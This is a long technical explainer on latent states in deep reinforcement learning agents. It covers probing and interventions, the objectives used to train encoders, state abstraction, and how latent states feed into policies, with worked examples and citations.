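# Do Learned Latent States Shape the Decisions of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents?

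## What is a latent state, and what would it mean for it to shape a decision?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that bring it reward. The agent may play a video game, control a robot or find its way through a maze. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks turn the agent's input, often the raw pixels of an image, into a choice of action. The latent state is a vector of numbers that the network computes between the input and the action. Researchers can often read facts out of this vector, such as where the agent is or what is in front of it, but this doesn't show that those facts affect what the agent does next, which is harder to establish.

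### Observation, action and reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes a loop in which an agent and its environment take turns. The agent passes its internal state to its policy, which picks an action. The environment responds with a new observation, which the agent uses to update its internal state. A policy usually gives a probability to each action instead of fixing on one. The notation π(a | z) means the probability of action a when the internal state is z.

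The agent also receives a reward, which is a single number. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. The agent observed a 128 by 128 pixel image and could move in four directions. It received a reward of +1 for reaching a goal object, such as a red cross, and −0.1 for every other move. An agent that reached the goal on its fifth move therefore received a total reward of 0.6.

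That total is the return. Most methods count later rewards for less, multiplying each by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the quicker route has a slightly higher return. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected return. Reward depends on the agent's actions and their results and doesn't directly constrain what the latent state contains, so researchers have to examine the network after training to find out.

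### The latent state

In some tasks, a single observation gives the agent all the relevant information about its surroundings, as a picture of a whole maze does. The standard mathematical model of such a fully observable task is the Markov decision process. Often, though, an observation gives only part of this information. In Murphy's example, an image of a door could come from many places, each of which may require a different action, so the agent also has to use information from its past.

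Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe two common ways to summarize past observations. One is to feed the network the last few observations together, as agents for Atari games often do. The other is to use a recurrent network, whose hidden state carries information from step to step. In theory, the ideal summary is the belief state, which is the probability of each possible state of the world given the whole history. Computing it exactly is infeasible in most tasks of interest, so a learned latent state is at best an approximation.

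The latent state at time t is a function of the observations so far:

zₜ = h(o₁, o₂, …, oₜ)

In recurrent agents h usually takes in the past actions as well. The part of the network that computes h is the encoder, and the policy then works from zₜ instead of the observations. (Some authors use "latent state" for the hidden state of the environment. Here it always means the agent's own vector.)

Researchers train encoders with many different objectives, and a latent state that suits one purpose may not suit another. Kim (2026) points out in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* that a latent state can support good predictions of future observations but lack distinctions that the reward depends on. A state that is good enough for choosing actions can also leave out most of the detail in the image.

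### Which content matters

If the policy reads only z, the observations can affect the action only through z. If we replace the entire vector with the one the agent would have had in another room, the agent acts as it would in that room. This holds by construction for both skilled and untrained agents, so observing it tells us little.

An experiment on a language model also shows that a state can control the next output without controlling the final answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), researchers replaced the model's internal state just before it mentioned one candidate answer with a state from elsewhere in the same text. In 70% of 397 cases, the model then mentioned the candidate associated with the substituted state. The paper calls this close to expected, because the full state just before a word must contain whatever the later layers need to produce that word.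 But the model's final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap.

Similarly, Brown and Young remark that a large enough collection of variables will "trivially" summarise an agent's behaviour, since one could take all the weights of the network. An informative claim has to be about something smaller that one can name, such as the side of the room where the agent has registered a door.

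### Three grades of claim

Suppose X is some property of the agent's situation, such as which side the door is on. Claims about X and the latent state come in three grades, and each grade requires different evidence.

*X is decodable.* A probe, which is a small model trained to predict X from frozen latent states, predicts X correctly on cases outside its training data. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) makes this precise by requiring the probe's average error on test cases to fall below a set threshold, which guarantees a minimum amount of shared information between X and the internal states. This definition does not involve the policy. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), probes could decode how two phrases were related from nearly every location tested in a language model, while the results of interventions differed much more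 sharply between those locations.

*X is causal* if changing the part of z that carries X, while holding the rest of z fixed, changes the probabilities of the actions. Harding's criterion of "use" also requires that removing the information about X makes the system worse at its task. Holding the rest fixed is hard because one vector carries many properties at once. An edit aimed at one property can damage another, and the damage can be mistaken for an effect of X. Harding therefore requires that probes for all the other properties give nearly the same readings after the edit, but concedes that experimenters will have to relax this requirement in practice.

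*X is representational.* Changing the content from x to x′ changes the action in the way that a matching change in the world would. In symbols, with s standing for the situation and s′ for the same situation except that X is now x′:

π(a | z(s) with X set to x′) ≈ π(a | z(s′))

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes an "as if" effect. A robot hand that closes on thin air presumably does so because some internal state had the effect that a real object would have had. Researchers have produced such an effect deliberately in a board-game network. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports that when they edited the network's internal record of the board, its predicted moves shifted in line with what would have been legal on the altered board.

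Philosophers disagree about what else representation requires. Harding adds that a state must be able to misrepresent, and tests for this by asking whether correcting the state's content when it is wrong improves the output. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits this condition, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own. The dispute seems to matter less for the study of agents, because an experimenter can create a misrepresentation by setting the door's side to "left" in the latent state while the real door is on the right, and the equation above gives the expected effect.

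The grades are not strictly cumulative, because a failed probe does not rule out a causal role. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a vision model that counts objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count with high accuracy from the parts of the internal state belonging to the objects, but replacing those parts did not affect the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the prediction, even though probes there recovered little about the count. Part of the explanation may be that a probe tests for information in one particular format, and later layers of the network may use a different one.

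### Content that helped only during training

A fourth possibility is that learning to encode X helped the agent become good at its task, even though X has no part in its decisions now. This is easy to confuse with a causal role. Many agents train with extra objectives, such as rebuilding the observation from the latent state or predicting some other quantity. Echchahed and Castro describe these auxiliary tasks as shaping the latent state indirectly and speeding up learning of the main task. Baker and colleagues say more generally that some aspects of a representation are useful because they "facilitate learning" and not because they help with the task at hand.

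Editing a trained agent directly tests what information it uses to make decisions, whereas retraining it without an objective does not. Suppose an agent learns faster when its encoder also has to predict wall colour, and performs worse when trained without that objective. Predicting colour may only have helped the encoder learn useful visual features early, such as edges and surfaces, which the policy then used to find doors. In that case, deleting the colour information from the trained agent would not change its decisions.

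A similar gap can exist between two parts of one agent. Many agents train a policy network, called the actor, alongside a critic, which estimates value and helps train the actor. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found that the actor and critic had learned different stand-ins for the real goal in one game. Information that affects the critic's estimates may therefore have no direct effect on the actor's choices.

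### Measuring the effect of a change

Causal claims need a notation that distinguishes observing a variable's value from setting it. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to be x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x. *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* illustrates the difference with stained fingers and lung cancer. Stained fingers predict cancer because they are a sign of smoking, but scrubbing them clean does not alter the risk. Formally, do(x) replaces the equation that normally determines X with the constant x and leaves the rest of the model unchanged (*External Validity*, 2015).

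With a neural network, a researcher can carry out this operation literally by running the encoder, overwriting one component of the latent state, and letting the policy continue from there. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to divide the factors that make up an agent's state into causal and non-causal ones, depending on whether intervening on them changes the action. Its example of a non-causal factor is the score displayed on screen in an Atari game.

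A simple measure of the effect of a component zᵢ compares the action probabilities before and after the intervention and averages over situations:

effect of zᵢ = average over z of D( π(· | z), π(· | z, do(zᵢ = zᵢ′)) )

Here zᵢ′ is the new value and D is a distance between two sets of probabilities. A convenient choice for D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. It is 0 if no probability changes and 1 if the agent switches entirely to actions that previously had zero probability. With two actions, it equals the absolute change in the probability of either one.

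The result depends on which situations are averaged, since a component may have little effect on the action in open corridors but a decisive one at junctions. The measure also covers only one step. In a recurrent agent, an edit may persist or fade as new observations come in, and a small change in one action can lead somewhere quite different twenty steps later. The change in return, or in where the agent ends up, is a better measure of these longer-term effects.

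### A door and a coloured wall

Consider an agent in a room with a single door, to its left or to its right. Its latent state holds two numbers. The door's side is d, which is +1 for right and −1 for left. The wall colour is c, which is +1 for green and −1 for grey. The agent goes right or left, and the log-odds of going right, that is the logarithm of P(right)/P(left), are 2d. This gives

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2d))

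which is 0.88 when the door is on the right and 0.12 when it is on the left.

A probe recovers both d and c without error, so decodability does not distinguish them. Interventions do, because flipping d changes P(right) by 0.76, from 0.88 to 0.12 or back, while flipping c leaves it unchanged.

Now suppose that in every training room the wall was green when the door was on the right and grey when it was on the left. Policies with log-odds 2c, 2d and d + c would then have behaved identically during training and earned the same reward. The table gives P(right) for all three, and its top two rows show the rooms that occurred in training.

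| Door | Wall | Log-odds 2d | Log-odds 2c | Log-odds d + c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | green | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| left | grey | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| right | grey | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| left | green | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Researchers cannot tell these policies apart by watching the agent in its training rooms, but they can by intervening, either by flipping c inside the latent state or by repainting a real wall. The do-notation distinguishes setting c from observing it. If the agent follows the door and doors are equally common on both sides, P(right | c = +1) is 0.88 in training, because green walls go with doors on the right. But P(right | do(c = +1)) is 0.50, because repainting a wall does not move the door, so colour predicts this agent's decision without causing it.

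The correlation is also a problem for probes. If door and colour always agreed in the data used to train a probe for d, the probe may detect c instead, in which case it would fail in rooms where they disagree.

A small change to the example shows how a content can be causal without being representational. Suppose the encoder writes the door's side into two components, d₁ and d₂, and the log-odds are d₁ + d₂. With the door on the right, P(right) is 0.88 as before. Flipping d₁ alone lowers it to 0.50, so the edit has a causal effect. But moving the real door flips both components and lowers P(right) to 0.12. Editing d₁ alone therefore leaves the agent undecided, and only flipping both components makes it behave as it does when the door is on the left.

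### Why it matters for real agents

Training environments contain correlations like this one, and agents can learn to follow the wrong one of the two correlated features. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. They also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour rather than shape.

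Such preferences would be hard to guess in advance. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the maze result and found that changing only the random seed used in training could produce an agent that preferred shape instead of colour. Brown and Young studied over a hundred agents and found that shape tended to guide behaviour more strongly than colour. Their agents were consistent, in that scores fitted to some of an agent's choices between pairs of objects correctly predicted, for about 90% of the remaining pairs, which object it would choose more often. All of these experiments intervene on the environment, so they show which features of the world an agent responds to but don't locate those features in its latent state.

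The location of a fault matters for correcting it. An agent that walks away from the door may have an encoder that put the door on the wrong side, or it may have encoded the side correctly but have a policy that follows the wall colour. The first agent needs a better encoder, while the second needs training in rooms where the wall colour doesn't match the door's side. The location also matters for deciding whether to trust an agent. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent which capably pursues the wrong goal may be more dangerous than one that simply fails, since it can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. A safety check that relied on a probe for d would pass the colour-following agent in every room, because its latent state correctly encodes the door's side even though its policy doesn't use that information.

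## How does an encoder learn a latent state, and what does it keep?

An encoder's weights start out random, and training changes them step by step to lower a loss, a number that measures the error on a prediction task. The encoder learns to keep the information that helps lower the loss, so encoders trained on different losses produce different latent states from the same observations.

The ordinary reinforcement learning loss can train an encoder without help, because the error in the policy or the value estimate passes back through the encoder's weights. Most recent methods add further losses, each with a weight λ that sets its importance:

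L = L_RL + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + …

Echchahed and Castro sort the methods into six classes, including the auxiliary tasks described earlier. Contrastive methods pull the latent states of related observations together and push those of unrelated observations apart, while non-contrastive methods only pull related ones together. Metric-based methods train the distances between latent states to match a measure of how similar the situations are for the task. The other two classes are data augmentation, which alters the training images, and attention, which learns a mask that selects the parts of the input that matter.

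### A ball and a flickering background

A small game shows how much the choice matters. The agent sees a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 in all. A ball of 2 by 2 pixels differs from the background by 1 in brightness. The ball has 63 possible horizontal positions, and each action moves it one position left or right. When it reaches the middle position, the agent earns a reward of 1 and the episode ends, so the best action is always to push the ball toward the middle. On every frame, the whole image also randomly becomes lighter or darker by 0.1, which has no effect on the game.

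An autoencoder joins the encoder h to a second network, the decoder g, which tries to rebuild the observation from the latent state. With N pixels, the loss is the mean squared error:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ (oᵢ − ôᵢ)², where ô = g(h(o))

The latent state has far fewer numbers than the image has pixels, so the encoder cannot keep everything. It does not need to store what is the same in every image, because the decoder can hold that in its weights. It only needs to store what varies between images, and differences that cover more pixels affect the loss more.

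Leaving out the ball adds 4 × 1² / 4,096, or about 0.001, to the mean squared error. Leaving out the flicker adds 0.1², or 0.01, because the flicker affects every pixel. An autoencoder with room for only one of them therefore has about a tenth of the error if it stores the flicker, even though the action depends only on the ball. With enough capacity and training, it would store both. Echchahed and Castro describe missing the relevant features as a common failure when those features take up a small part of a cluttered observation.

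### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder outputs a probability distribution q(z | o) over latent states instead of a single one, and its loss has a second term:

L = E[−ln p(o | z)] + β · KL( q(z | o) ‖ p(z) )

The first term is the reconstruction error, expressed as the negative log-probability that the decoder gives to the true image. For a decoder with fixed Gaussian noise, this amounts to squared error. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far q lies from a fixed reference distribution p(z), usually a standard Gaussian. If q is Gaussian with mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ in each dimension, the divergence is

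½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1)

The KL term is zero when every μⱼ is 0 and every σⱼ is 1, in which case the latent state contains no information about the observation. Averaged over observations, the KL term is at least as large as the information that z contains about o. Storing a fact in z therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the KL term multiplied by the weight β.

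In the ball game, storing the flicker takes one binary choice per frame, which is 0.7 nats of information (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms), and removes a squared error of 41 summed over the pixels. Storing the ball's exact place among 63 by 63 positions takes 8.3 nats and removes an error of 4. If the reconstruction term is the summed squared error, storing the flicker lowers the total loss for any β below about 59, while storing the ball's position lowers it only for β below about 0.5. An ideally trained encoder would therefore record the flicker and leave out the ball for any β between these values.

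World models often use a version of this loss in which the reference distribution is learned. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) describes the version used in Dreamer, a widely used family of agents that learn a world model and train their policy inside it. Dreamer's loss adds up the errors in reconstructing the image, predicting the reward and predicting whether the episode continues. It also includes a KL term, which compares the encoder's distribution, computed with the new observation, to the forecast that the latent dynamics made without it. This term penalises content that the model could not have predicted, such as a random flicker. But the penalty stops once the divergence falls below 1 nat, so the encoder could keep 0.7 nats of flicker without penalty if nothing else added to the divergence.

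### Contrastive learning

Contrastive methods do without a decoder. They take an observation, a related observation (the positive) and several unrelated ones (the negatives), and train the encoder so that the latent state z of the first resembles that of the positive, z⁺, more than those of the negatives, zᵢ⁻. The usual loss is InfoNCE:

L = −E[ ln ( exp(sim(z, z⁺)) / ( exp(sim(z, z⁺)) + Σᵢ exp(sim(z, zᵢ⁻)) ) ) ]

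Here sim is a similarity measure, such as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The fraction is the probability of picking out the positive from the whole set, so the encoder keeps features that help to do this, and their size in pixels no longer matters.

What the encoder discards depends on how the designer builds the pairs. The designer can make the positive by altering the same image, for instance by cropping it or changing its brightness. If the alterations include brightness, the flicker is useless for matching and the encoder can drop it. This works for the ball game, but only because the designer knew in advance that brightness was irrelevant. Alternatively, the designer can use the next frame as the positive and frames from other episodes as negatives. The flicker is again useless because it changes randomly between neighbouring frames, but the ball's position helps identify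 the match because the ball has moved by only one column.

This second approach has a weakness when the background stays the same throughout an episode. If the background is either light or dark, it rules out only half of the negatives, so the encoder still gains from tracking the ball. But if each episode has its own detailed background, the background is enough to identify the right frame, and the encoder gains nothing from tracking the ball. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) found this failure in two contrastive architectures, on simulated and experimental recordings. Its remedy is to draw the negatives from the same recording as the positive, so that all the candidates share a background and the encoder can't use it to tell them apart.

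### Predicting the next latent state

An encoder can also learn by predicting its own future output. The latent dynamics F take the current latent state and action, and the loss compares their prediction with the encoder's output for the next observation:

L = ‖ F(zₜ, aₜ) − h(oₜ₊₁) ‖²

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) points out that this loss has a trivial solution, in which the encoder maps every observation to the same constant and so makes the next latent state perfectly predictable. Researchers call this collapse. In a milder form, the latent states vary in only a few directions and the rest are redundant.

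One remedy is the stop-gradient. During each update, the training program treats the target h(oₜ₊₁) as a fixed number, so the encoder cannot lower the loss by moving the target towards the prediction. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes the rule for a linear encoder Φ and a linear predictor P, with x and y as successive states, η as the learning rate and sg as the stop-gradient:

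Φ ← Φ − η ∇_Φ E‖ PᵀΦᵀx − sg(Φᵀy) ‖²

Many agents instead compute the target with a slowly changing copy of the encoder, whose weights are a running average of the encoder's past weights. The constant encoder still has zero loss under either scheme, so both schemes work by changing the path that training takes. The predictor has to keep up with the encoder for this to work, so Hauri and Zenke train the predictor at a higher learning rate.

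Other remedies change the loss so that the constant solution is no longer a minimum. VICReg penalizes latent dimensions that vary too little across a batch and pairs of dimensions that are correlated. *LeWorldModel* (2026), a decoder-free world model that learns directly from pixels, adds a single term called SIGReg, which pushes the latent states in a batch towards a standard Gaussian distribution. Its training loop, as described in *stable-worldmodel* (2026), encodes every frame of a clip, predicts each next latent state from the earlier ones and the actions, averages the squared errors, adds SIGReg with weight λ, and updates the encoder and predictor together. Resani and Shi (2026) note in *Do-JEPA* that gradients also flow into the targets, so LeWorldModel does not rely on a stop-gradient.

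In the ball game, an encoder trained to predict the next latent state keeps the ball's column instead of the flicker, the reverse of the autoencoder, even without any information about reward. Suppose each latent number must have a variance of 1. If a number stores the flicker, it is unpredictable, and the best guess has a mean squared error of 1. If it stores the ball's column, the error is 0, because the current column and the push determine the next column exactly.

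But if the brightness stayed fixed for a whole episode, it too would have an error of 0. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) proves a general version of this. An encoder that copies only fixed background noise into the latent state has no prediction error. If the noise also varies enough between episodes and its components are independent, the encoder avoids the variance and correlation penalties too, so its total loss is zero even though the latent state contains nothing about the objects in the scene.

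The same paper tested this in a setting similar to the ball game. A single dot moved on a noisy background for 17 frames, with each action giving its displacement. The researchers trained encoders on a million such sequences, then used a linear probe to recover the dot's position. The noise was either random or a photograph, and it either changed on every frame or stayed fixed within a sequence. All the methods worked with changing noise, but latent prediction failed with fixed noise, whether it used VICReg or a contrastive loss. Reconstruction, with its settings tuned separately for each type and level of noise, found the dot in every condition with noise up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot. This is better than the calculation for the ball might suggest, but that calculation describes an encoder short of capacity, which a well-tuned encoder may not be. Without tuning, reconstruction did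 much worse at high levels of changing noise.

The experiment also included an inverse-dynamics loss, which trains the encoder by predicting the action from two successive latent states. The resulting encoder keeps whatever the action controls, and it located the dot well in all conditions. It failed in a further test with three dots because it ignored useful objects that the agent did not move. Inverse dynamics may work better as a supplement, as in *H-JEPA* (2026), which adds it to latent prediction to stop the encoder from storing only the constant background. The paper's analysis still cannot separate a distractor that moves predictably, such as a clock or a fan, from the background.

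Resani and Shi address the problem through the training data. They save the full state of a simulator and run it forward twice, once with an action and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. The model has to predict the difference between the two latent futures. A fixed background cancels out if it only adds a constant to the latent state. Adding this prediction loss to LeWorldModel's architecture reduced the error in predicting the effects of actions by 28.4%. Training from scratch with the loss made ordinary predictions less accurate, but adding it to an already trained model did not. The method also requires a simulator that can restore its state exactly, which rules out most real robots.

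### Decoder-free world models

These techniques have let several recent agents drop the decoder. Hauri and Zenke remove image reconstruction from Dreamer and train the latent dynamics to predict an embedding of the next observation. The encoder computes this embedding from the image alone, without the recurrent memory, so the model cannot make the target easier to predict by changing what it remembers. The loss is the negative cosine similarity between the predicted and actual embeddings, with a stop-gradient on the actual embedding. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) uses a transformer to predict a similar target from the history. It argues that matching a latent state to the embedding of the same frame, as some earlier decoder-free methods did, does not train the state to be predictive over time.

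Whether a decoder helps seems to depend on what the agent does with its latent state. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) found that removing the decoder hurt policy learning, whereas *LeWorldModel* had reported that removing it improved planning. The later paper suggests that planning benefits from a compact state without visual detail, while learning a policy and a value estimate may benefit from richer information about objects. This explanation is a conjecture, since neither result isolates the cause. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) compared reconstruction with two decoder-free losses in a shared Dreamer framework. Reconstruction generally performed best, though the ranking changed with the type of observation.

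### Predicting reward and value

None of the losses so far refers to the task. The simplest one that does trains the latent state to predict the reward, usually together with the value of each action. The value of taking action a in latent state z is written Q(z, a). With the best policy assumed from then on, the loss is

L = ( R(zₜ, aₜ) − rₜ )² + ( Q(zₜ, aₜ) − [ rₜ + γ maxₐ Q(zₜ₊₁, a) ] )²

The first term compares the predicted reward R with the actual one. The second compares the predicted value with the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. In practice the program treats the target in square brackets as fixed.

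In the ball game, the flicker now contributes nothing to the prediction error, but the ball does. If the ball is equally likely to be in any of the 62 columns other than the middle and the agent pushes at random, one push in 62 earns the reward. A reward predictor that ignores the ball then has a mean squared error of about 0.016, and one that tracks the ball has none.

An encoder trained on the reward term alone would keep too little, however. When the ball is 20 columns to the left or right of the middle, neither push earns an immediate reward, so the encoder can give both situations the same latent state, although they require opposite actions. The value term separates them. With γ = 0.9, pushing towards the middle is worth 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.135 and pushing away 0.9²¹ ≈ 0.109. The difference is only 0.026 and shrinks further with distance, so the agent needs accurate value estimates before the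 value term does much to make the encoder distinguish left from right at long range.

In theory, an encoder trained to predict both values and next latent states does not need a separate reward loss. Ni and colleagues prove that if both predictions are exact, the expected reward equals Q(z, a) minus the discounted value of the best action in the next latent state. For example, pushing a ball towards the middle gives 1 − 0 = 1 from one column away and 0.9¹⁹ − 0.9 × 0.9¹⁸ = 0 from 20 columns away, which are the correct rewards.

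Grimm, Barreto and colleagues make the general case for this approach in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that because an agent has limited capacity, its model should use that capacity for what value-based planning needs instead of for predicting every transition correctly. TD-MPC2, an agent for continuous control, similarly trains its encoder on rewards, values and next latent states together, with no decoder.

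One can also sort the contents of a latent state by relevance to reward without discarding the irrelevant parts. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) re-encodes the output of a frozen encoder, trained by reconstruction, into four groups of numbers. Two groups receive the action as an input, and a reward predictor can read only two of the four. The loss is L_rec + λL_rew, where L_rec trains the four groups together to reproduce the original latent state. When the researchers changed only the background of a scene, most of the resulting change appeared in the groups that the reward predictor cannot read.

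### Bisimulation metrics

A bisimulation metric measures how differently two situations behave. Two situations are close if every action gives similar rewards in both and leads on to situations that are themselves close. In the form common in deep reinforcement learning, the distance d satisfies

d(i, j) = maxₐ [ |R(i, a) − R(j, a)| + γ W_d( P(· | i, a), P(· | j, a) ) ]

P(· | i, a) is the distribution of next states after action a in situation i. W_d is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If each action has only one possible result, W_d is the distance between the two results. Since d appears on both sides of the equation, one starts from a guess and applies the equation repeatedly until d converges. The encoder then learns by minimising the squared difference between d(i, j) and the distance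 between the latent states of i and j.

Two frames that differ only in their flicker are at distance 0, because their rewards and futures are the same. The distance is 1.81 if the ball is one column left of the middle in one frame and one column right of it in the other. Pushing right wins immediately from the first frame but not from the second, which contributes 1. The agent can still win from the second frame two steps later, which contributes a discounted 0.81. If the ball is instead 20 columns from the middle on either side, the distance is about 0.14. The encoder therefore drops the flicker and keeps the ball's position, with finer resolution near the goal.

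Bisimulation also guarantees that the best achievable values of two situations never differ by more than d. This guarantee weakens in practice because most methods approximate the Wasserstein distance, which takes a lot of computation to calculate exactly. Many methods also measure d under the agent's current policy, so the distances the encoder is trained to match keep changing during training.

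### Which distinctions may a latent state drop?

State abstraction theory is about which states an agent could treat as identical without harm. In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman grouped earlier proposals into five types of abstraction, which *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates. Each type sets a condition that two states must meet to be merged. In the table, each condition is weaker than the one above it, and the last column gives two states that can first be merged at that level.

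| Name | What must be the same in both states | Example of a newly permitted merger |
|---|---|---|
| φ_model | the reward, and the chance of reaching each merged state, for every action | the same ball position with different flicker |
| φ_Qπ | the value of every action under every policy | one state pays 0.9 now, the other pays 1 a step later, with γ = 0.9 and nothing after that |
| φ_Q* | the value of every action under the best policy | two corridors to the same prize, one with a pit that only a poor policy falls into |
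| φ_a* | the best action and its value | two states that differ only in how bad the inferior actions are |
| φ_π* | the best action | a ball 1 column and a ball 20 columns left of the middle |

Exact bisimulation corresponds to the top row. The types are nested, so any abstraction that meets one condition also meets all those below it. Each step down allows more merging of states because it preserves less information. The conditions range from preserving what will happen, to preserving what each choice is worth, to preserving only which choice is best.

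*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, gives an example with four variables: coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour. An abstraction that preserves the optimal value of every action must keep X, Y and colour. One that preserves only the best action and its value needs just X and Y, because changing the colour is never the best action. One that preserves only the best action needs just X.

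Planning in the merged states finds an optimal policy for the first four types but can fail for the last, φ_π*, because merged states share a single value estimate. An average over states one step and twenty steps from the goal is wrong for both. Q-learning, which estimates values from experience, can fail in the same way. Walsh and colleagues note that methods which search for a policy directly may still succeed. An agent could therefore play the ball game perfectly with a latent state that records only which side the ball is on, and a probe of that state could not recover the ball's distance from the middle.

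These conditions limit which states an encoder may merge, but don't require it to merge any. An encoder that keeps every detail of the state satisfies all five, including φ_π*. A latent state that contains the flicker may therefore still be adequate for choosing actions, but its adequacy doesn't explain why the encoder kept the flicker.

Ni and colleagues extend part of this ordering to partially observable tasks and use it to classify existing agents. An encoder that supports exact prediction of rewards and next observations also supports exact prediction of rewards and next latent states, and an encoder that does the latter preserves the optimal values. Neither implication holds in reverse. Agents trained only on value belong to the weakest class, TD-MPC to the middle one, and world models with a decoder to the strongest. This is compatible with Kim's point that a state can predict observations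 well and still lack what control requires, because Ni and colleagues require exact prediction, and of rewards as well as observations. An autoencoder would have to keep the ball to rebuild every frame of the ball game perfectly, but a real one leaves some error and can omit the ball while rebuilding the image almost perfectly.

### Rare rewards and changed tasks

Reward-based objectives fail when the agent rarely earns a reward. In the ball game, an agent that starts 20 columns from the middle and pushes at random needs 860 steps on average to reach the goal. Until then every reward is 0, so a constant latent state is enough to predict them all, and the value targets contain no information either. If no rewards differ, d = 0 satisfies the bisimulation equation for every pair of situations, and the encoder learns to merge them all. Echchahed and Castro describe remedies that add an internally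 generated reward for exploration and an inverse-dynamics loss. In the ball game, the inverse-dynamics loss would preserve the column from the start, since the pushes control it. Next-latent prediction and reconstruction also work without reward, so many agents combine them with a reward loss.

An encoder trained by bisimulation on one task can discard information that a later task needs. Suppose the agent now earns its reward by pushing left when the picture is light and right when it is dark. The encoder learned to ignore brightness on the old task, so no new policy can recover brightness from its latent state, and the encoder has to be retrained. The autoencoder with too little capacity did badly on the first task, but its latent state already contains the brightness that the new task requires.

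Walsh and colleagues propose learning from several tasks and keeping every variable that matters in at least one of them. They concede that these variables may not be sufficient if the sample of tasks is small or the new task is unusual. *CausalDreamer* keeps content that is irrelevant to reward in separate groups, so a later task could in principle use it. But in four new environments, neither its latent state nor the original latent state made planning meaningfully better than acting at random.

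## By what routes does the latent state reach the action?

An encoder may store the ball's position, but the position affects behaviour only if some later computation uses it to choose an action. Deep reinforcement learning agents do this in three ways. Some feed the latent state straight into a policy. Others do the same but train the policy on rollouts generated by a world model. A third group plans at decision time, using a world model to compare the predicted results of several actions.

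In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) distinguish between using a learned model to act better and using it to learn better, and note that one agent can do both. Breaking a trained model can change the agent's next action only if the agent uses the model to act.

### Reading the latent state directly

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built an agent for a car-racing game with a policy that fits on one line. A variational autoencoder compresses each video frame into a vector z of 32 numbers. A recurrent network keeps a memory vector h, which it updates after every step from the old h, the current z and the action. (In this section h always means a memory vector and not the encoder function.) The policy, which they call the controller, computes

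a = W[z, h] + b

Here [z, h] is the two vectors joined end to end, W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants. The action a consists of three numbers, for steering, acceleration and braking. The controller has 867 parameters, made up of the three constants in b and 288 weights for each output, one for each of the 32 numbers in z and the 256 in h. The autoencoder has 4.3 million parameters and the recurrent network has 0.4 million, so almost all of the agent's processing takes place before the controller.

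Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random driving, trained the autoencoder on the frames, and then trained the recurrent network to predict a probability distribution for the next z. They trained the controller last, and it was the only part that learned from reward. For this they used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many settings of the controller's 867 parameters and moves towards the ones that score best.

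Although the recurrent network was trained to make predictions, the agent doesn't use them while driving. At each step it encodes the frame, applies the formula and updates h. Ha and Schmidhuber argue that the agent doesn't need to "plan ahead", because h already contains information about what is likely to come next. The controller that read both z and h scored 906 on average over 100 trials, just above the 900 needed to solve the task. A controller that read only z scored 632 and wobbled on sharp corners, and adding a hidden layer raised its score to 788. Since each controller was trained separately, the scores don't show which contents of h the full controller relies on.

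Because the controller is linear, adding Δz to z changes the current action by W_z Δz, where W_z is the part of W that multiplies z. The controller maps the 288 numbers in [z, h] to three outputs, so at least 285 independent directions of change in [z, h] leave the current action unchanged. An edit along one of these directions can still affect later actions, since the edited vectors feed into the next h.

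The recurrent network also has an output layer that forecasts the next z from h. The controller never reads this forecast, so scrambling that layer in the trained agent would not change how the car drives. But changing the rule that updates h could affect the driving one step later.

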